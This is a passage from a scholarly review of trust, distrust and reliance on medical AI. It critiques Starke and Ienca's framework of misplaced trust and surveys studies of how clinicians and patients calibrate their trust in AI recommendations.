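Starke and Ienca themselves anticipate one difficulty, which concerns users who check every answer. The objections to the convenience case and the outlying-answer case do not come from any published critic.

A patient who uses a program merely because it is convenient may never have made the assessment that Starke and Ienca's definition of trust requires. The best reply is that she assessed the wrong features. She found the program quick and clear, and concluded, perhaps without noticing, that its recommendations were good. The definition does not specify which features she must assess. This reply fits Starke and Ienca's complaint that such trust lacks a "proper investigation", but it fits less well with the phrase "without cognitive scrutiny" in the same sentence. Whether or not her reliance counts as trust, she runs the same risk by handing over a decision thoughtlessly.

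When an untrustworthy system happens to give a sound recommendation, a user can find this out by comparing it with guidelines. But if she checks every recommendation this way, she gives the system no discretion, and Starke and Ienca concede that she is not trusting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar example, in which one person supposedly trusts another to drive straight home but secretly follows the car all the way. Buying extra insurance would be compatible with trust, because it limits the damage from an accident without checking up on the driver.

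Starke and Ienca answer that a user might see one sound recommendation and trust the system from then on. That could happen, but one sound recommendation is such a poor reason that the case seems hard to distinguish from trust for a wrong reason. A better example would involve more evidence. A hospital might compare Watson's advice with that of its own oncologists for many patients, find 96% agreement and stop checking. If the study's design made disagreement unlikely, the hospital would have reasonable grounds for trusting a system that does not deserve it.

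The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust well-grounded only if the trusted party is trustworthy, but accepts that trust can sometimes be justified even when the trusted party is not. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* recommends promoting only trust that is justified, well-grounded and plausible. The hospital's trust would fail that standard, and Starke and Ienca could call it misplaced without implying that the hospital was careless.

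Doubting an outlying answer hardly looks like a mistake either. A doctor who rejects a dangerous recommendation is doing her job. Starke and Ienca agree that this may help the patient, but they object to disregarding the system's suggestions "altogether". On the best reading, the error is to generalise from one bad answer, just as the charlatan's patient generalises from one good one. In both cases the supposedly right reason concerns a single answer, while the trust or distrust concerns the whole system. The table would be clearer with a fourth question about whether the particular answer was good.

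Deciding how much one error should count is harder. An ordinary error by a program with a known error rate is weak evidence against it. Recommending bevacizumab for a patient with severe bleeding is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the program fails to account for something basic. The review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* reports two studies in which patients felt that people could learn from their mistakes but that AI systems could not in the same way. This concern is reasonable if nobody changes the software, since it may repeat the error with the next similar patient. But developers can correct a program, and IBM told STAT that it had released 11 updates to Watson in a year.

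### De Proost and Pozzi on institutions

De Proost and Pozzi (2024), in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, also ask how people should not engage with medical AI, but they examine institutions instead of individual users. They mention Starke and Ienca only once, in a list of authors who discuss distrust, and do not criticise the eight cases directly.

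They argue that asking why Black people and other marginalised groups do not trust medical AI treats distrust as a failing in the patients and ignores what hospitals have done to cause it. One of their examples is an algorithm that many US hospitals used to allocate care and that referred Black patients less often than white patients. Sagona and colleagues explain that it used healthcare costs as a measure of need, although the health system spends less on Black patients even when they are sicker. Another example is NarxCare, which estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Doctors may believe its score over the patient's own account, and she has no effective way to clear her record or find out what produced the score.

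De Proost and Pozzi adapt Katherine Hawley's account, on which distrusting someone means believing that she has a commitment but not relying on her to meet it. They point out that a patient may distrust a hospital and still rely on it because she has nowhere else to go. They add that she can justifiably distrust an institution that ought to have a commitment to caring properly for people like her but shows none. Their remedy starts with the institution acknowledging the wrongs that led to the distrust.

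Starke and Ienca largely avoid this objection. Their minority patient is one of only two cases they treat as justified, and the prejudiced people in their examples are racists and antisemites. Because they define distrust as a disposition, they can also count the patient with nowhere else to go as distrusting the system, since she would withhold the decision from it if she could.

The objection has more force against the knowledge that Starke and Ienca attribute to the minority patient. Her distrust is justified because she knows what data the developers used, something few patients know. Suppose another patient from the same group distrusts the system because the hospital has treated her family badly. She can infer little about the training data from the hospital's record, but the record may indicate how carefully the hospital checks software for people like her. Starke and Ienca could therefore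 accept that record as a right reason for distrust if the system is bad. If the system is good, they would have to class her distrust as misplaced, and they call someone who needlessly forgoes a good system an "overly suspicious trustor". De Proost and Pozzi would ask what the hospital had done to make her suspicious, which none of the eight cases covers.

Piehl, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Between map and maze*, review 82 publications on trust in healthcare AI, including both papers. They object to treating distrustworthiness as a fixed property, separate from people's judgements of it, and ask who decides how much trust is appropriate. Watson's reception in different countries partly supports their objection. Danish doctors found that Watson relied too heavily on American studies, while a hospital leader in Taiwan expected it to be useful because his country followed American guidelines.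 Starke and Ienca can allow for such differences by specifying the task and the patients. But some faults do not depend on who is judging. Bevacizumab, for example, would have been dangerous for a patient with severe bleeding in any of these countries.

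## Over-trust, under-trust and calibrated trust among clinicians and patients

Much of automation researchers' account of how trust goes wrong comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), in which John Lee and Katrina See argued that people should neither follow machines blindly nor reject them wholesale. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, quote their definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can and cannot do. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, describe over-trust as confidence that a system does not merit, and under-trust as the rejection of a system that is safe and reliable. Under-trust can also do harm in medicine, for instance if a radiologist ignores a reliable program's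 warning and misses a tumour.

Starke and Ienca do not use the terms over-trust, under-trust or calibrated trust, but their eight cases overlap with them. A patient who trusts a bad system over-trusts it, and one who distrusts a good system under-trusts it, whether or not the reason is relevant. This accounts for four of the six cases of misplaced trust or distrust. The other two are trusting a good system because it is convenient and distrusting a bad one because of a conspiracy theory about its maker. Neither is a mistake if calibration concerns only the level of trust, but Starke and Ienca count both as misplaced because they also consider the person's reasons.

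Calibration allows for degrees of trust. A doctor may be right to trust a program that is correct nine times in ten, but still over-trust it by treating its answers as certain. The eight cases don't cover this situation because they classify systems only as trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Research on automation also considers reasons. Peters and Visser argue that raising trust can correct under-trust, but that people avoid over-trust only if they can identify reasons not to rely on a system. They call this healthy distrust. Starke and Ienca's minority patient, who knows which populations the developers left out, has such a reason.

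In all eight cases, the person deciding whether to trust is a patient or an unspecified "end-user", not a clinician. Physicians appear only as people whom patients trust or distrust. Clinicians are in a different position from patients because they can usually compare the AI system's answer with their own.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, two clinicians each diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly on their own. Their hospital installs an AI system that is right in 90 cases, and both decide to follow it every time, so each makes 10 errors instead of 20. The first follows it because she has read its validation study and the second because it is convenient, but their trust is equally high and equally well calibrated.

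Then the company replaces the system with one that is right in only 60 cases. The first clinician checks how the new version performed in validation, stops following it and makes 20 errors. The second finds it as convenient as the old one, keeps following it and makes 40. Judging a system by its convenience could also lead to under-trust. If the replacement were right in 95 cases but awkward to use, the second clinician might abandon it and make 20 errors, while the first would make five.

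The first clinician does better only because she checks. If nobody tells her about the replacement, she will make 40 errors too, even though she has a good reason for her trust. A defender of calibration could add that the second clinician's main fault is failing to adjust his trust. De Visser and colleagues, whose work on human–robot teams Peters and Visser describe, treat calibration as continuing for as long as the team works together. On that view the two approaches are close, because trust that adjusts to every change in a system's quality would pass Jacovi and colleagues' causal test. A person's reason for trusting a system would then be evidence of whether her trust will adjust when the system changes.

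Trust can be hard to calibrate even when someone has a relevant reason for it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the system a short track record. The suggestions for 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

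### What experiments measure

In the invented example, each clinician either always or never follows the system. In practice, people decide case by case, so many researchers study reliance, or what people do with advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Starke and Ienca hope that attention to people's actual reasons will connect ethics with this kind of research, but many experiments do not record them.

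Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured trust and reliance separately. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases each. Every case included an AI recommendation, which was correct in ten cases and deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale before learning whether it was correct. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones, with 50 missing answers counted as rejections. Overall, they accepted about two-thirds of the recommendations, although fewer than half were correct.

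Yet participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings, by about 0.8 points on average. This suggests that trust ratings are a poor guide to behaviour, although the averages do not show that the people who doubted a recommendation were the ones who accepted it. Choudhury and colleagues did not ask participants for their reasons, but they found that people who already intended to use AI gave its recommendations higher ratings. Starke and Ienca would presumably call that intention a wrong reason to trust a recommendation, since it has no bearing on whether the recommendation is right.

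Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to measuring reasons. They built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answer and its sources. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 110 of 171 cases and passed up good advice in the other 61. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases.

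Their judgements of the sources help to explain both kinds of error. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time when they did not. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only eight of 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA's advice, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. The last two groups are small, and the association does not prove that the sources changed anyone's mind.

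A supporting source is a relevant reason to accept an answer, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw such support and on 66% of the rest. The physicians who gave up a correct answer for a wrong one that seemed to have support therefore probably did so for the right kind of reason. This resembles Starke and Ienca's case of trusting the untrustworthy for a right reason, except that here a generally helpful system gave a bad answer.

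Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but relied little on AI overall. According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), novices tend to over-rely on clinical AI because they are worse at detecting its errors, while experts may under-rely on it.

Patients have less knowledge than clinicians to check advice against. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024 and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used their usual methods, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The models identified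 a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the chatbots identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

Part of the problem was that users left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Users then omitted many of these correct suggestions from their final answers. This apparent under-reliance need not reflect under-trust, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only about a third were correct. Even a user who trusted the chatbot completely might not have known which one to choose.

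Bean and colleagues mainly measured reliance and report only a few reasons for it. One user said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back information to test the chatbot's suggestions, which is much closer to the assessment Starke and Ienca ask for. Tone may matter less than the first user's remark suggests. *But it sounded confident* compared accurate and inaccurate chatbot advice in confident and tentative versions, and accuracy had the strongest effect on trust, though participants tended to find the chatbot confident whichever version they read. Such comparisons can show what trust depends on without asking people to explain why they trust a chatbot.

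### The wider literature

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that only 57 measured trust explicitly. Of these, 41 used self-reports, 17 looked at behaviour and six measured calibration, with some studies using more than one method. Self-reports can be hard to interpret. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of more than 13,000 patients, 43.6% trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis. The question was about AI in general, so the figure doesn't show whether patients trust AI too much or too little.

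Some of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed found that clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI system make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected. This supports Starke and Ienca's claim that people may wrongly dismiss a good system because of one bad answer. Strong and colleagues recommend measuring stated trust, behaviour and calibration together. That would be a clear improvement, but it would not have distinguished the two clinicians in the invented example before the company replaced the system. Researchers would have to ask the clinicians for their reasons, or change the system and see who notices.

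Piehl and colleagues found over-trust and under-trust in 11 of the publications they reviewed. They extend their objection about fixed properties to calibration, because calibration requires a stable level of trustworthiness to measure trust against. Error rates provide part of that standard, but they do not show which errors matter most or how many are acceptable, and a hospital and its patients may disagree about both.

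### The 2025 consensus study

Starke and Ienca returned to the subject as lead and senior author of *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*. The study began with a three-day workshop in Lausanne in September 2022, shortly before their article on misplaced trust appeared online. Its 18 experts, most of them based in Europe, first agreed on five cases and a framework for analysing them. Small groups then wrote up the cases, and finally the experts compared the results and commented on the draft.

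Starke and Ienca's cases were a program that reads chest X-rays, one that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care, a website that looks for signs of disease outbreaks, a robotic hand support that stroke patients control through brain signals, and an algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients.

The experts agreed on a minimal definition of trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific healthcare task, and agreed that people should promote only warranted trust. The study cites the 2022 paper, which contains both ideas, and keeps its division between intrinsic and extrinsic features that support trust. But the new definition no longer says that trust rests on an assessment of the system. This makes the patient who chooses a program for its convenience easier to classify, because she can now trust it without having assessed it, and her trust is unwarranted.

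The agreement is not very surprising, because the organisers recruited people who worked on trust in AI, and the study acknowledges a bias towards those who find the concept useful. The 18 participants included Ferrario and Jongsma, whose work Starke and Ienca had drawn on.

The study mainly adds context. For each case, the experts describe the setting, the people involved, the causes and effects of trust, and the "framing factors" that influence how people see the system. Staff in intensive care work under time pressure and may be weary of false alarms. Patients are the main people who need to trust the robotic hand support. They may use it at home, and science fiction may influence what they expect of it. The eight cases leave out nearly all of this context.

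The X-ray program also shows why one level of trust for a whole system can be too crude. It reports on normal scans by itself and sends possibly abnormal ones to a radiologist. In a test on about 10,000 scans from Finland, it flagged 99.8% of abnormal scans (its sensitivity) but cleared only 36.4% of normal ones (its specificity). A hospital might reasonably let it decide that a scan is normal while treating its warnings as little more than a reason for a second look.

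The experts left out distrust because they thought it deserved its own paper, so four of the eight cases have no counterpart in the study. No patients, nurses or hospital administrators took part. One limitation stated in the study is that its framework does not separate trust before people use a system from trust during use, yet the two clinicians in the example differ only in their trust during use.

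### The call to guideline writers

Starke and Ienca end their 2022 article by asking the producers of AI ethics guidelines "at all levels" to incorporate its considerations. They do not specify what a guideline should require, or who should assess a system on behalf of patients who cannot. Guideline writers could infer that they should not treat users' trust as a sign of success and should try to prevent misplaced distrust as well as misplaced trust. They would have to turn the criteria for internal and external trustworthiness into specific requirements themselves.

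Later work gives more guidance. The consensus study recommends that developers document where their systems are likely to make errors, and that institutions focus on using AI in a trustworthy way rather than on increasing trust. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly.

Training physicians to evaluate AI output may not be enough to prevent over-trust. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional cases after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. All could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Physicians who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning,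 while those whose suggestions contained errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so part of the gap may reflect the second group receiving fewer correct suggestions. The trial also did not measure why physicians followed the advice.

The worked example suggests that hospitals should tell clinicians when a supplier replaces or substantially changes an AI system, and give them the new validation results. This would help the first clinician, who might otherwise trust the new system because of a study of the old one. The second clinician might ignore the notice, so someone at the hospital would also need the authority to withdraw a system with poor results, even if its users find it convenient.
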